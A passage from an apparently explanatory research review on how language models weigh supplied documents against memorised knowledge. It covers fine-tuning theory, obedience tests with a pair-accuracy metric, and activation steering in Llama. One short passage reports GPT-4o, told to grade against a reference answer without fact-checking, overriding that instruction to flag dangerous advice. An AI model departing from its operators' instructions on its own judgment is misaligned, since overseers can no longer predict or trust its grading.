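Here a_c and a_s are the attention weights on the context and the subject, and u_c and u_s are the scores they give to the right answer. A positive g moves attention towards the context. In a context-critical example, the subject doesn't help predict the answer, so u_c is larger than u_s and g is positive. For a redundant example, the proof assumes that the subject predicts the answer better than the context does, so g is negative.

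The proof then follows two training steps:

1. At the start, the context and the subject each get half of the attention. The context-critical examples have the larger total effect, so the first step moves attention towards the context.
2. After that step, further attention on the context does less for the context-critical examples. If the learning rate (the size of each step) is right, the redundant examples now have the larger total effect, and the second step moves attention back towards the subject.
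3. In a test conflict, the context and the subject favour different answers. The context's share of the probability is p_c / (p_c + p_m), where p_c and p_m are the probabilities of the context's answer and the memorised one. This share is higher after the first step than either before it or after the second.

To get this result, the researchers assume that there are at least as many context-critical examples as redundant ones, that each fact appears only once, and that the vectors for different words have a very regular geometry. They also freeze the weights that determine what each word contributes to the answer, so training can change only where the head attends.

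These assumptions make the proof a looser match for the intuitive story than it first appears. Emmy's example reaches a probability of 0.97 in the table, whereas the frozen contributions in the small model keep a context-critical example below one half. Its loss therefore never gets close to zero. The reversal in the proof comes instead from the product a_c × a_s, which is 0.25 when attention is evenly split and 0.09 when it is split 0.9 to 0.1. Attention becomes more lopsided on the context-critical examples, so their effect shrinks faster. But this difference between the two groups gets smaller as the dataset grows, and the learning rate the proof requires has to grow roughly in proportion to the number of examples.

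The proof therefore shows that a mixture of these examples can produce a rise and a fall in a simple network, but not that Llama's fall has the same cause. It also doesn't establish how far reliance should fall or whether it should end below its starting point. Llama's average attention on the context rose and fell during tuning on Alpaca, but attention may not fully measure reliance, because later layers in a deep network can use information that earlier ones have moved out of the context. For real models, the filtering experiment is much better evidence than the proof.

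Two further results suggest why ordinary tuning data might worsen this decline. Examples that have no context and require only recall add to the movement towards the subject. And if training can also change what each word contributes, the model starts to memorise the context-critical facts. After learning that Emmy played the violin, it no longer needs the text the next time it sees her example. Remedies suggested by the theory, including adding false contexts to the training data and updating only some of the weights, helped on some conflict tests but not on others.

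*Context Scaling is No Free Lunch* (2026) gives some support to the more general idea that training favours whichever source makes the loss easiest to reduce. The researchers pretrained models on artificial tasks and varied the number of worked examples in each prompt. On tasks with bitwise and string operations, longer contexts made the models depend more on the examples and do worse when the examples conflicted with the real rule. Longer contexts had no such effect on a task called mod10. The researchers conclude that dependence grows only where using the examples is easier than learning the rule. Goyal and colleagues saw reliance fall rather than grow, but the same explanation fits both results.

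### Losing track of the user's text

A second line of evidence comes from a test in which the text doesn't conflict with the model's memory. Wang, Bai and colleagues (2024), in *On the loss of context-awareness in general instruction fine-tuning*, asked whether tuned models had become worse at finding information in a prompt. They hid a sentence about eating a sandwich in Dolores Park inside a long, unrelated text, then asked the model a question that the sentence answers. The score is the share of the sentence's key words that appear in the reply. Each model took 400 versions of the test, which varied the length of the text and the position of the sentence.

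Six of eight open models with 7 to 27 billion parameters did worse after tuning than their base versions. Most losses were a few points, but one model fell from 100% to 84.71%.

When the researchers then removed the chat template, the markers that separate the user's words from the assistant's, all eight tuned models improved. The one that had fallen to 84.71% went back up to 99.32%, so it could clearly still find the sentence, and the chat format had been lowering its score.

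A likely reason is that the markers change where the model attends. Wang and colleagues examined one head in a middle layer of each model and found that adding the template moved attention away from the user's words and towards the first few words of the assistant's reply. They suggest that models learn this from conversations they can answer without paying much attention to the user's text.

To test whether attention was responsible, the researchers changed it by hand. In selected heads, they multiplied the attention on everything except the user's words by a number α below 1, then rescaled the weights to add up to 1. If the user's words have 0.6 of the attention and α is 0.5, the other 0.4 becomes 0.2, and rescaling raises the user's share to 0.75. This raised Llama 2 13B Chat's score from 92.07% to 93.75%, less than half the way to the 95.78% it reached without the template. They chose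 the best α on this same test, which slightly inflates the result. On DROP, a reading test that also requires arithmetic, the change made the model slightly worse.

Reduced attention therefore explains at most part of the loss. Llama 3 and Gemma 2 models also attended less to the user's words with the template, but they still found the sentence every time in texts of up to 4,000 tokens.

### A marker for examples that need the text

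As a remedy, Wang and colleagues propose keeping all the examples in the training data but labeling those that depend on the user's text. They ran the data through a small tuned model and measured each response's average attention to the user's messages. If the average was above 0.6, they added a special marker to the instruction. Only 10% of the instructions in ShareGPT, 18% in UltraChat and 23% in WizardLM met this threshold. After training, users can add the same marker to a request when the answer should come from the supplied text.

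They tried this with three base models and three datasets, which makes nine comparisons with ordinary tuning. These are the results for Llama 2 7B:

| Tuning data | Hidden sentence, ordinary (%) | Hidden sentence, marker (%) | SQuAD, ordinary | SQuAD, marker |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ShareGPT | 33.78 | 70.07 | 76.78 | 79.09 |
| UltraChat | 98.50 | 97.25 | 83.81 | 85.76 |
| WizardLM | 73.75 | 92.54 | 82.89 | 83.13 |

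The marker improved the SQuAD score in all nine comparisons, though never by more than 3 points. On the hidden-sentence test, it helped in six, made no difference in two and hurt in one. The choice of dataset often mattered more than the marker. For example, ordinary tuning on UltraChat gave a much better score than tuning on ShareGPT with the marker.

The effect on general quality was less consistent. On MT-Bench, where GPT-4 rates replies to varied requests out of 10, six of the nine models improved and three got worse. The largest drop was from 6.49 to 5.74. The researchers left the marker on for this test, although a user would presumably leave it off for requests without a document. They also warn that the model may learn to associate the marker with other features of the selected examples, such as their style. Labelling a random set of examples the same way would show how much of the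 benefit comes from the selection.

The marker is a kind of instruction about sources, but it is a code the model learns in training rather than a sentence. None of these tests shows whether the marker would make a model rely on a false passage over its own memory.

### Whether the two accounts compete

Goyal and colleagues tested which answer a model gives when the text and its memory disagree, while Wang and colleagues tested whether it can find a sentence that its memory is unlikely to contradict. As with long documents, a model that fails to find the text can appear to favor its memory. But this is unlikely to explain much of the fall in Llama's reliance on the text, because the conflict passages were only about a paragraph long.

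In the abstract of the published version, Wang and colleagues trace the problem to training examples whose responses hardly depend on what the user wrote. This is close to Goyal and colleagues' account of redundant contexts, but the two groups identify these examples differently. Goyal and colleagues measure how predictable the response is without the context, while Wang and colleagues measure how much the model attends to the user's whole message, including the instruction, when producing the response. A request for a poem about a particular dog could therefore score highly on attention without including a document.

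The accounts could differ on the role of the chat format. If the bias depended entirely on the chat markers, removing them should restore a model's reliance on the context when it conflicts with memory. But the tuned models that Pandere and colleagues tested moved towards memory on short false claims even without the markers, so the markers can't be the only cause. A direct test would be to give Llama the same conflicts with and without the template, both when its reliance on the context peaks and at the end of tuning. If the fall disappeared without the template, both groups would probably be describing the same bias.

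For now, the accounts are largely compatible. The gradient argument offers a reason why the bias appears late in tuning, and the template experiment suggests that the model learns to apply the bias mainly in conversations.

### Evidence from newer models

The evidence for the rise and fall comes from three 2023 base models, and the study closest to a replication reports no such pattern. In *Emergence of Context Characteristics Sensitivity in Large Language Models*, Wangsajaya, Yu and Augenstein (2026) tuned Llama 3.2 1B on the data for OLMo 2 and tested it during training, partly with Goyal and colleagues' own conflicts. The model gave the context's answer about 80% to 90% of the time throughout instruction tuning and preference training.

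This is evidence against a universal pattern, but the experiment's smaller model or its newer, more varied tuning data could explain the result. A model with 1 billion weights has less knowledge than one with 7 billion, so fewer of its training examples would be redundant. Tuning a larger model on the same data could distinguish these explanations.

Wangsajaya and colleagues mainly studied which contexts a model uses. During instruction tuning, their models became more likely to follow passages that were short, fluent and similar in wording to the question. (The abstract lists "high length" among the preferred features, but the results show a preference for shorter passages.) Preference training reversed much of this shift in the 1-billion-weight model but strengthened the preference for similar wording in Llama 3.1 8B, which had different training data. Average reliance can therefore stay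 steady while the kind of text a model relies on changes.

Another experiment supports the idea that the make-up of the tuning data matters. In *Context-Informed Grounding Supervision* (2025), an earlier version of the paper by Lee and colleagues, the researchers tuned base models on the same instructions and responses with and without relevant context. They then tested the models on questions where the passage contradicts the usual answer:

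| Base model | Tuned without context | Tuned with context |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 54.1 | 75.1 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 60.7 | 72.3 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 58.2 | 71.0 |

This fits the prediction that recall-only examples make a model rely more on its memory. The models tuned without context also attended more to their own responses, much like the models with chat templates. But training with context made the models gradually lose some of their stored knowledge, which may partly explain why they followed the passage. The scores also come from the end of training, so they can't show whether reliance was higher earlier.

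Comparisons of finished models mostly show that tuning reduces reliance on the context. *It's Not What You Say, It's How You Say It* (2026) found that newer model families generally follow the context less after tuning, although the tuned Qwen3 8B followed it 18.1% more than its base version. In *Sentence-Level Contextual Entrainment in Large Language Models* (2026), tuning reduced the effect of context by 40% to 70% on one dataset and had inconsistent effects on another. Neither result shows whether reliance rose before it fell. To find out, researchers need copies of a model saved during tuning, which the companies behind the leading closed models don't release.

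## Does a model obey when told which source to use?

Recent chat models are good at following instructions to use only a short document, but much less consistent at following instructions to ignore it. In one test, all five models relied on the document when told to. When told to use their own knowledge instead, the best model still repeated the document's false claim in about 5% of cases, and the worst in more than half. Models disobey each instruction more often when given longer passages about disputed questions.

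### Pair accuracy

A context-following rate can't measure obedience on its own. A model that always repeats the document scores 100% when the instruction is to use the document, but it would give the same answers if the instruction were to ignore it. Pair accuracy, the measure that Minder and colleagues propose, avoids this problem by scoring each question under both instructions. In simplified notation, it is

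pair accuracy = (C₁M₁ + C₂M₂ + … + C_N M_N) / N

where N is the number of conflicts. Cᵢ is 1 if the model gives the context's answer to question i when told to use the context, and 0 if it doesn't. Mᵢ is 1 if the model gives the correct answer from its parametric knowledge when told to ignore the context, and 0 if it doesn't. For the prompt that claims London is the capital of France, the possibilities are:

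| What the model does | Told to use the context | Told to ignore the context | C × M |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always follows the context | London | London | 1 × 0 = 0 |
| Always answers from memory | Paris | Paris | 0 × 1 = 0 |
| Obeys both instructions | London | Paris | 1 × 1 = 1 |

A model that always uses the context, or always ignores it, has a pair accuracy of zero because it fails one of the two instructions on every question. A model that knew both answers and picked one at random each time would average 25%. Pair accuracy can't exceed the lower of the two separate scores. If a model succeeds on 100% of questions when told to use the context and 60% when told to ignore it, its pair accuracy is 60%.

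M depends on whether the model has learned the correct answer as well as on whether it follows the instruction. If a model ignores the context as instructed but has learned that the capital of France is Lyon, M is 0, the same as if it had answered "London".

### Training models on both instructions

Minder and colleagues call their test controllable context sensitivity. It uses false encyclopedia-style paragraphs that a language model wrote about 23 kinds of facts. In one, the Finnish-born Pasi Rautiainen moves to Tunisia and becomes an honorary citizen, and the model being tested has to complete "Pasi Rautiainen is a citizen of" with one word. The instruction is either a sentence or a number. The sentence is "Only consider the context in answering the query" or "Ignore the context in answering the query". The number is a weight, given as "Context weight: 1.00" to use the context or set to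 0 to ignore it.

Llama 3.1 8B Instruct reached a pair accuracy of about 88% with 10 worked examples in the prompt and about 90% after fine-tuning on 2,048 examples, though a later comparison in the same paper gives 95% for the fine-tuned model. Without examples or fine-tuning, it scored well below the 73% it reached when the researchers dropped the instruction and adjusted the network directly.

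Ten examples are far too few to teach a model facts or how to copy a word, but they can show it what the instruction means, because the same paragraph can appear twice with opposite instructions and answers. Some of the untrained model's failures may also come from conflicting directions in the prompt. A system message told it to answer "considering the provided context", and in half of the cases the next message told it to ignore that context. The examples make clear which direction has priority.

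The researchers then tested how far the skill carried over to two harder kinds of question. A multi-step question might ask which country Tunis is in, given a context in which London is the capital of France and Tunis is in the same country as London. The answer from the context is France, and the answer from memory is Tunisia. An arithmetic question might ask for (5 + 1) / 2, given a context that redefines 5 as 9. The answer from the context is (9 + 1) / 2 = 5, and the answer from memory is 3.

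| Test for Llama 3.1 8B Instruct | With 10 examples | After fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|
| Same kind of question as in the examples | About 88% | About 90% |
| Multi-step questions | Much lower | Slightly lower |
| Arithmetic | Much lower | Much lower |

Mistral 7B did much worse on both new kinds of question, while Gemma 2 9B did about as well on multi-step questions as on the original ones. A low arithmetic score doesn't necessarily mean that a model ignored the instruction, since it can try to use the new value and make a calculation error. The models were better at using the context when it stated the final answer, as in "(5 + 1) / 2 = 7", than when it changed only part of the problem. They had apparently learned to follow instructions to copy an answer better than instructions to reason from a premise.

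A Llama model fine-tuned on the numerical weights also did well with the sentences, but one fine-tuned on the sentences struggled with the weights. Minder and colleagues point out that an instruction-tuned model already has practice with instructions in ordinary language, whereas "Context weight: 0" may mean nothing to it. This is some evidence that instruction tuning helps models follow the sentences, but all the models in this comparison had been instruction-tuned, so they could also have learned the meaning of "ignore" in pretraining.

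### One false sentence and an explicit instruction

Larger chat models can follow an instruction to use a supplied document, or to use their own knowledge instead, without being shown any examples. In a preprint, Jeripity Venkata tested five such models on PopQA questions with no instruction about sources, and then gave them 100 of the questions again with instructions. Each prompt included one false sentence, labelled as a document. One version began "Based ONLY on the following document, answer the question" and told the model not to use prior knowledge. The other told the model to use its own knowledge, not the document, and warned that the document might contain errors.

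The preprint reports a context-following rate of 100% for every model with the first instruction. With the second, the reported rates range from 6.1% for GPT-5.5 to 70.8% for DeepSeek V3. These totals don't match the preprint's breakdown by popularity. For DeepSeek, the breakdown gives 76.5% for the 34 least popular questions, 72.7% for the 33 in the middle and 39.4% for the 33 most popular, which adds up to 26 + 24 + 13 = 63 cases out of 100.

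The likely explanation is that the totals leave out replies that gave neither the document's answer nor the model's own, as the preprint's main regressions do. Sixty-three cases are 70.8% of 89, which would mean that DeepSeek gave 11 such replies. The same calculation works for the other four models:

| Model | Reported rate when told to use its own knowledge (%) | Document's answer, of 100 | Own answer, of 100 | Neither, of 100 |
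|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 6.1 | 5 | 77 | 18 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 7.6 | 5 | 61 | 34 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 11.8 | 6 | 45 | 49 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 50.6 | 41 | 40 | 19 |
| DeepSeek V3 | 70.8 | 63 | 26 | 11 |

The last two columns assume that explanation is correct. If it is, the models repeated the document a little less often than the totals suggest and gave their own answers much less often. According to the preprint, Claude gave its trained answer 92.4% of the time when told to use its own knowledge, but the figure would be 61% out of all 100 questions. The perfect scores for the first instruction need the same correction, since a note to the breakdown gives the rates within the popularity groups only as 91% or higher.

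Pair accuracy can't exceed the share of questions on which a model gave its own answer, so it would be at most 77% for GPT-5.5 and 26% for DeepSeek. Even these limits may be too high. GPT-5.5 had answered only 62% of the full set of 450 questions correctly without a document, so the software may have counted some wrong answers because they matched what the model had said earlier.

Gemini and DeepSeek show why it helps to separate obedience from knowledge. Without a document, both answered fewer than half of the full set correctly. When told to rely on its own knowledge, Gemini usually gave its own answer or some third reply, so it was about as obedient as GPT-5.5 but less knowledgeable. DeepSeek usually repeated the document despite the same instruction, perhaps because it didn't know the answer. But it still did so 39.4% of the time on the most popular questions, where a lack of knowledge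 is a less likely explanation.

In a sample of 100, a count of 5 is compatible with a true rate of roughly 2% to 11%, so the differences between GPT-5.5, Claude and Gemini mean little. The gap between those three and the other two models is much too large to be chance. Jeripity Venkata links this gap to whether a model is closed or open, but with only three closed models and two open ones, the test can't separate that explanation from differences in size, training or knowledge.

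Only the second instruction includes a warning about errors, and a model that distrusts the document because of that warning will score as if it had obeyed the instruction to ignore the document. Testing the same instruction without the warning would show how much of the obedience depends on the warning.

Instruction tuning may make it easier for models to follow an instruction to answer from a passage than one to ignore it, because mixtures like FLAN's give them practice only at the former. *Task Competence Is Not Instruction Following* (2026) describes a similar weakness in small language models, which often give the standard answer to a familiar task even when the instruction asks for something else.

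### Plausible passages and disputed questions

*Task Matters*, by Sun, Bai and Dredze, tests a wider range of instructions and gives a less flattering picture. The researchers kept the underlying questions the same and turned them into five tasks that call for different sources:

| Task | What the prompt asks for | What counts as correct |
|---|---|---|
| Extraction | Copy the sentence that answers the question | The sentence in the passage |
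| Passage only | Answer strictly from the context | The passage's answer |
| Own knowledge | Ignore everything given and use your own belief | The model's earlier answer |
| Both sources | Combine your knowledge with a source that may be unreliable | Both answers |
| Two passages | Reflect all the given contexts | Both answers |

The questions come from collections in which sources disagree. One is about the most common occupation in Kodimunai. According to one passage, many residents live from fishing, and according to another, many work in fields such as IT, medicine and trading. To find out which answer a model favored, the researchers asked it in several wordings whether each answer was correct. They kept a question only if the model consistently accepted one answer and rejected the other.

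They then gave the model one of three passages. The first agreed with its earlier answer. The second was a real passage for the other side, which they call a plausible contradiction. The third was a version that GPT-4o had rewritten to be implausible. When told to use its own knowledge, GPT-5.2 had the following accuracy:

| Passage in the prompt | GPT-5.2's accuracy when told to use its own knowledge (%) |
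|---|---|
| Agrees with the model | 89.2 |
| Plausible contradiction | 33.7 |
| Implausible contradiction | 71.8 |

The first score is weak evidence of obedience, because the model could have taken the answer from either source. The important result is that the score dropped by 55.5 points when the passage argued plausibly for a contradicting answer, but by only 17.4 points when the passage was implausible. The open models scored lower overall but followed the same order. Qwen2.5-14B, for example, scored 76.7% when the sources agreed, 25.7% when the passage was a plausible contradiction, and 48.4% when it was an implausible one. When the researchers added an explanation of why the contradicting answer was right, Qwen's score fell to 4.1%, so it almost never kept to its own answer.

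Models also often failed to use the passage when instructed to answer only from it. GPT-5.2's accuracy was about 31 points lower when the passage was implausible than when it agreed with the model's earlier answer, even though the prompt prohibited outside knowledge. The researchers call this the largest such gap in their study, but their results show a gap of about 46 points for Qwen2.5-14B.

The extraction task shows that these failures are not mainly due to trouble finding the information. When the models only had to copy the relevant sentence, contradictions made little difference, and some models did slightly better with implausible passages. One passage, for example, attributes the grooves on Phobos, a moon of Mars, to a dance party held by a witch. A model can find and copy that sentence and still not choose the answer that the sentence supports.

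The models also had trouble using both sources. When the contradiction was plausible, none of the five open models selected exactly the two correct answers in more than about 2% of cases. The prompt may partly explain this. The models were told to combine the source with their own knowledge and could select several answers, but they weren't asked to give the answer from each. A reader might also take "combine" to mean weighing the evidence and choosing.

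Models that grade other models' answers face a similar conflict. The researchers told GPT-4o to assume that a reference answer was correct and not to check facts. One question was whether people can treat a toothache at home, and the reference answer was yes. The response being graded also said yes, but it repeated advice from the context to use sandpaper and motor oil. GPT-4o correctly said that the advice was dangerous, but it went against its instructions by marking the response as incorrect. On 50 examples, its agreement with human graders was 0.79 on a scale where 1 is perfect, compared with 0.90 between the humans.

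### Why the results for GPT models differ

When told to use its own knowledge, GPT-5.5 repeated the document in about 5% of cases, while GPT-5.2 gave the wrong answer in about 66% of cases with a plausible contradiction. These figures measure different things, and the gap is much smaller when both models are compared by how often they gave their own answer, counting every reply. GPT-5.5 did so for 77 of 100 questions, and GPT-5.2 did so for 71.8% when the passage was implausible. The main disagreement is about plausible passages, which Jeripity Venkata did not test.

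His false sentences offer no evidence, and some are absurd. The software picked each false answer at random from names of the right type, so an Assyrian king from about 1800 BCE became the father of the American politician Rand Paul, and a film-maker who died decades before *Breaking Bad* was made became its director. The plausible passages in *Task Matters* come from real sources and contain answers that some people accept. That study provides the best evidence that plausibility matters, because GPT-5.2 scored 38.1 points higher with implausible passages than with plausible ones on the same questions.

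The type of question probably matters too. A film has a known director, so one false sentence is no reason to change one's mind about who it was. But a model's belief about the main occupation in Kodimunai may be little more than a guess, and a passage about the place is good evidence. If the prompt then asks for the model's "own belief", that could mean the belief before or after reading the passage, but the scoring accepts only the earlier one. Some answers counted as disobedience may therefore reflect a reasonable change of belief, although the prompt does say to ignore everything given.

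The answer formats also differ. Jeripity Venkata's software searched free-form replies for names. *Task Matters* gave the model four options, let it select more than one and asked for an explanation. An honest model might select both answers to a disputed question, which counts as an error when the test expects one. This seems to explain only a small part of the open models' failures, since partial credit for such replies raises Qwen2.5-14B's score on plausible contradictions only from 25.7% to 32%. GPT-5.2 may behave differently.

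The studies also used different versions of GPT and different instructions, and only Jeripity Venkata's prompt warned about errors, so neither 5% nor 66% is a general rate of disobedience. Testing one model on both sets of questions, with the same instruction and free-form replies, would show how much each difference matters.

### The wording of the instruction

*Task Matters* tested whether more forceful instructions improve obedience in two small models, Mistral 7B and OLMo 2 7B. The weak instruction was to "try to answer" from the named source, the neutral one was to answer only from that source, and the strong one was that the model "MUST strictly and exclusively" do so. Averaged over the tasks, Mistral's score rose from 46.5 with neutral wording to 49.5 with strong wording, but OLMo's fell from 44.5 to 30.8.

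For Mistral, strong wording raised accuracy on own-knowledge questions with a plausible contradiction from 15.3% to only 23.1%. The researchers conclude that the pattern across types of passage stays the same whatever the wording, but this holds for own-knowledge questions and not for passage-only ones. With neutral wording in this experiment, Mistral did better on passage-only questions with a plausible contradiction (57.5%) than with an agreeing passage (44.8%), the reverse of the main result for the same model. Something other than the conflict evidently affects Mistral's passage-only results.

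Rephrasing the question can work better than telling the model to use the context. *Context-faithful Prompting for Large Language Models* (2023) compared direct instructions to read the context with "opinion-based" prompts, which present the context as a narrator's statement and ask what the narrator thinks. In the running example, the narrator would say that the capital of France is London, and the prompt would ask which city the narrator thinks is the capital. In the paper's tests, opinion-based prompts and counterfactual demonstrations (worked examples whose answers contradict common knowledge) were the most effective methods.

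Unlike a stronger instruction, the opinion question removes the conflict between a model's training to be truthful and its training to obey. "London" is a false answer to "What is the capital of France?" but a true answer to the question about the narrator. The improvement therefore doesn't show that the model has become more willing to give a false answer on request.

*Shaping the Document, Not the Model* (2026) suggests that the requested length of the answer matters too. It compares ten ways of telling a model to rely on a passage, including "Only use the context to answer", a request to role-play in a world where the context is accurate, and an order to follow the context even if it is false. The researchers put each instruction between the passage and the question and added a request for a one-word answer. With the instruction's wording unchanged, this request raised the context-following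 rate from 88.5% to 96.1% for a Mistral model and from 80.6% to 99.4% for a Gemma model.

When the models were not asked for a one-word answer, they often gave the false answer and then withdrew it, which the scoring treated as a failure. Such a reply follows the instruction in substance and warns the reader, but a one-word limit leaves no room for the warning. Requiring short answers can therefore make models look more obedient, while a test that allows free replies can count a useful correction as disobedience.

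The wording of a question can affect which source a model uses even when the prompt contains no instruction about sources. Fouilhé, Asher and Muller (2026), in *Memory vs. Context?*, tested 31 base and tuned models with false statements about capitals and other facts. They compared a question-and-answer layout with incomplete sentences such as "Of course, the capital of Poland is". For Qwen3-14B, switching between the two changed the share of answers from memory by 95 percentage points, with the false statement unchanged. (The abstract gives a maximum of 80.) This is as large as any effect of an explicit instruction in Jeripity Venkata's test. Researchers who compare instructions about sources therefore need to keep the question identical, as pair accuracy requires.

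Other text in the prompt can also work against an instruction. In *Lexical Redefinition Reveals Context-Sensitive Instruction Following* (2026), the prompt states how the model should interpret a word, while a sentence elsewhere uses the word differently. One such sentence can reverse the instruction's effect. If the same holds for instructions about sources, one example of an answer taken from the document might undo a direction to ignore the document. That would fit Minder and colleagues' finding that 10 examples make such a difference.

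Instructions about sources work better when nothing in the model's memory contradicts the document. *When the Knowledge Runs Out* (2026), a pilot study, gave models reference material that answered only some parts of a question. Without an instruction to stay within the material, Claude Haiku 4.5 made an unsupported claim on 140 of the 196 parts the material didn't cover, or 71%. Adding one sentence with this instruction reduced the rate to zero. For Llama 3.1 8B, the same sentence reduced the rate from 90% to 6%, but the model also began to withhold answers on 7% of the parts the material did cover.

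The models that stayed within the supplied material still sometimes misread it. For instance, the material said that many job sites prohibit bots, but one answer was just "No". An instruction can keep a model from adding facts without making it report the supplied facts accurately. The pilot is also easier than a test in which the material contradicts what the model learned in training, because the model only has to leave information out and never has to give an answer it would not otherwise give.

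### Reasoning before the answer

Many current models can write out their reasoning before they answer, which might help them notice and apply an instruction about sources. *Are These Programmers Ripe Enough to Eat?* (2026) tested this with translation. The prompts gave a word a meaning that conflicted with what the model had learned. The paper tested five instructions, one of which was to ignore the supplied meaning.

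Without extra reasoning, GPT-5.5 used the supplied meaning in 29.08% of the cases where it should have ignored it. With medium reasoning, it never used the supplied meaning in those cases, and it used the ordinary meaning in 97% of them. It still used the supplied meaning almost every time under the other four instructions. Measured by pair accuracy, GPT-5.5 with medium reasoning had close to full control over which meaning it used.

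Reasoning had the opposite effect on two open models. Across all five instructions, Qwen3-8B used the supplied meaning in 56.68% of cases without its thinking mode and 98.63% with it. For Qwen3-32B, the rate rose from 88.43% to 99.55%. The instruction to ignore the meaning accounts for a fifth of the prompts. Even if both models, with thinking on, used the meaning every time under the other four instructions, Qwen3-8B must have used it in at least 93% of the cases where it should have ignored it, and Qwen3-32B in at least 97%.

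More reasoning therefore helped the model that already followed the instruction most of the time, but made the other two almost always rely on the context. This is possibly because a model that writes at length about a supplied definition keeps repeating it, which strengthens its influence. The reasoning results in *Task Matters* don't settle this, because the researchers supplied the added explanations, which argued for one side. Comparing the models' reasoning could help by showing whether the Qwen models mention the instruction to ignore the meaning but fail to apply it, or never mention it.

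## What happens inside the network when a model chooses a source?

A model seems to follow an instruction about sources in two stages. Layers near the middle of the network encode which source the prompt specifies, and later layers then bring in the answer from that source. In Llama 3.1 8B, researchers can control which source the model uses by setting a single number inside the network, with no instruction in the prompt. This also works in the base model if the prompt includes worked examples, which suggests that pretraining builds the mechanism and instruction tuning mostly connects it to plain requests. The evidence comes from fairly small open models giving very short answers.

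### Swapping internal states between two prompts

The main method is activation patching. Researchers run a model on two prompts that differ in one respect, copy part of the network's internal state from the first run into the second, and see whether the second answer changes. Minder and colleagues used pairs like this one:

| | First run | Second run |
|---|---|---|
| Context | The capital of France is London | The capital of France is London |
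| Instruction | Ignore the context | Only listen to the context |
| Question | What is the capital of France? | What is the capital of France? |
| Normal answer | Paris | London |

If the second run answers "Paris" after the copy, the copied state must contain either the decision to ignore the context or the answer that followed from that decision. Copying the whole state would reproduce the first run, so the aim is to find a small part that is enough to flip the answer.

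Minder and colleagues copied only what the attention heads add at the last word of the prompt, where the network makes its prediction. Llama 3.1 8B has 32 layers, which gives more than four billion possible sets of layers, so they searched in steps. They first looked for an unbroken range of layers that made the first run's answer highly probable somewhere in the network, then added any later layers that were suppressing it. They counted a probability of 0.88 as high and required the answer to finish 0.3 ahead of its rival. The researchers chose these cut-offs, and some other sets of layers also worked, so the layer numbers are approximate.

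### From the instruction to the answer

They ran the search on the version of Llama they had fine-tuned to follow both instructions. Copying the attention outputs of layers 12 to 16 was enough to flip the answer in either direction.

The middle layers seem to carry the choice of source, which later layers use, rather than the word "London" itself. When the copy switched the model towards the context, the context's answer remained improbable until after layer 24.

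To find where the answers enter, the researchers kept the instruction the same and changed the question or the document. In one test, both prompts said to ignore the context, but one asked about France and the other about Italy. In another, both said to use the context, but the documents named different cities. The answer from memory entered mainly between layers 13 and 18, while the answer from the context could enter using only layers after 23. Neither answer could be switched effectively without layer 24, so the researchers suggest that this layer reads the decision and loads the matching answer. The two stages are easier to separate for the context's answer than for the memorised one, which enters at almost the same depth as the instruction.

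Earlier research places most memorised facts in the feed-forward blocks, the parts of each layer that process one word at a time. Minder and colleagues tested these blocks by copying their outputs in every layer at the last word. The first run's memorised answer reached an average probability of only 54%, compared with 86% when they copied the attention outputs of just seven layers. A likely explanation is that feed-forward blocks retrieve "Paris" while processing an earlier word such as "France", and attention then carries that answer to the end of the prompt.

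### One direction for the choice

After layer 16, the network represents the last word of the prompt as a vector of 4,096 numbers. Minder and colleagues looked for a single direction in that space that encodes the choice of source. Write h₁ and h₂ for the vectors in the first and second runs, and u for a direction of length 1. The dot product u·h measures how far a vector extends along u. Replacing only that part of the second vector gives

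h₂′ = h₂ + (u·h₁ − u·h₂) u

The researchers kept the model's weights fixed and adjusted u until this replacement made the second run produce the first run's answer as often as possible.

They could then do without the first run and set the value to a constant c:

h′ = h + (c − u·h) u

In the paper's notation, the edited vector is (I − P)h + cu, where P = uuᵀ projects a vector onto the direction u and c is the new value along u. The researchers set c to +6 for the context and −6 for memory, the values that had worked best on a separate set of examples. In a made-up two-dimensional example, u is (0.6, 0.8) and h is (5, 0), so the current value along u is 3. Setting it to −6 means subtracting 9u, which gives (−0.4, −7.2) and leaves the part of h at right angles to u unchanged.

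With this method, they removed the instruction from the prompt and measured pair accuracy using both settings:

| Version of Llama 3.1 8B | Pair accuracy when steered, with no instruction |
|---|---|
| Fine-tuned on the task | 83% |
| Ordinary tuned model, no examples | 73% |
| Base model, with 10 examples | Above 83% |
| Base model, no examples | 0% |

The fine-tuned model scored 95% in this comparison when it had the instruction and no steering, so steering one number in one layer recovers most of its ability. The ordinary tuned model did much worse with the written instruction than with steering, so it could already answer from either source. The instruction apparently didn't change the number enough.

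Steering from outside shows only that the direction can control the answer, and a model might normally choose some other way. To check, the researchers measured the value along u when the instruction was present. The further apart a version's values were for the two instructions, the better it did on the task, with a correlation of 0.908. These versions aren't independent cases because they are variants of one model, but Mistral 7B and Gemma 2 9B each had their own direction, with correlations above 0.87. The scale varies a lot between models. Gemma needed a value of −100 to answer from memory and +150 to answer from the context, and in Mistral the signs were reversed.

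Steering with the direction was relatively ineffective on a base model that the researchers had fine-tuned on the task. They suggest that this model's weights had moved furthest from those of the model in which they found the direction.

### What the base model's scores mean

The base model has had no instruction tuning or training on this task. With 10 examples in the prompt, it still responds when researchers change its value along a direction they found in a tuned model. Its later layers must already be able to use this value to retrieve the matching answer, because changing it should have had no useful effect if tuning had built the mechanism from scratch. This supports the view that tuning lets a plain instruction trigger an existing ability.

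The base model's 0% without examples looks like evidence against this view. Minder and colleagues attribute the result to the model's lack of training in following instructions. But the model can't have failed by misunderstanding "ignore the context", because the steered prompt contains no instruction about sources. It contains only a general request for a one-word answer that considers the context, followed by the passage and the query.

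The chat format is one possible cause. The researchers gave the base model the same chat markers as the tuned one, and the base model may have continued the text with something other than an answer. Hewitt and colleagues also point out that formatting may affect how easily a model follows instructions. Ten examples would fix this problem by showing the base model what comes after the markers.

A pair accuracy of 0% could also mean that the base model always used the same source. Its separate scores for +6 and −6 would show whether it did that or produced no usable answers.

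Other experiments favour the explanation based on format. In *Taming Knowledge Conflicts in Language Models*, Li, Chen and Tong (2025) tested the base version of Llama 3 8B, a close relative, on six sets of facts. When the context was a single false sentence, the model gave the true answer 11.0% of the time. Telling it to rely on memory raised this to 70.1%, not far below the 78.7% it scored with no false context. So a base model can sometimes follow an instruction about sources without tuning. Against long, coherent passages, the same instruction raised the score only from 0.4% to 3.7%.

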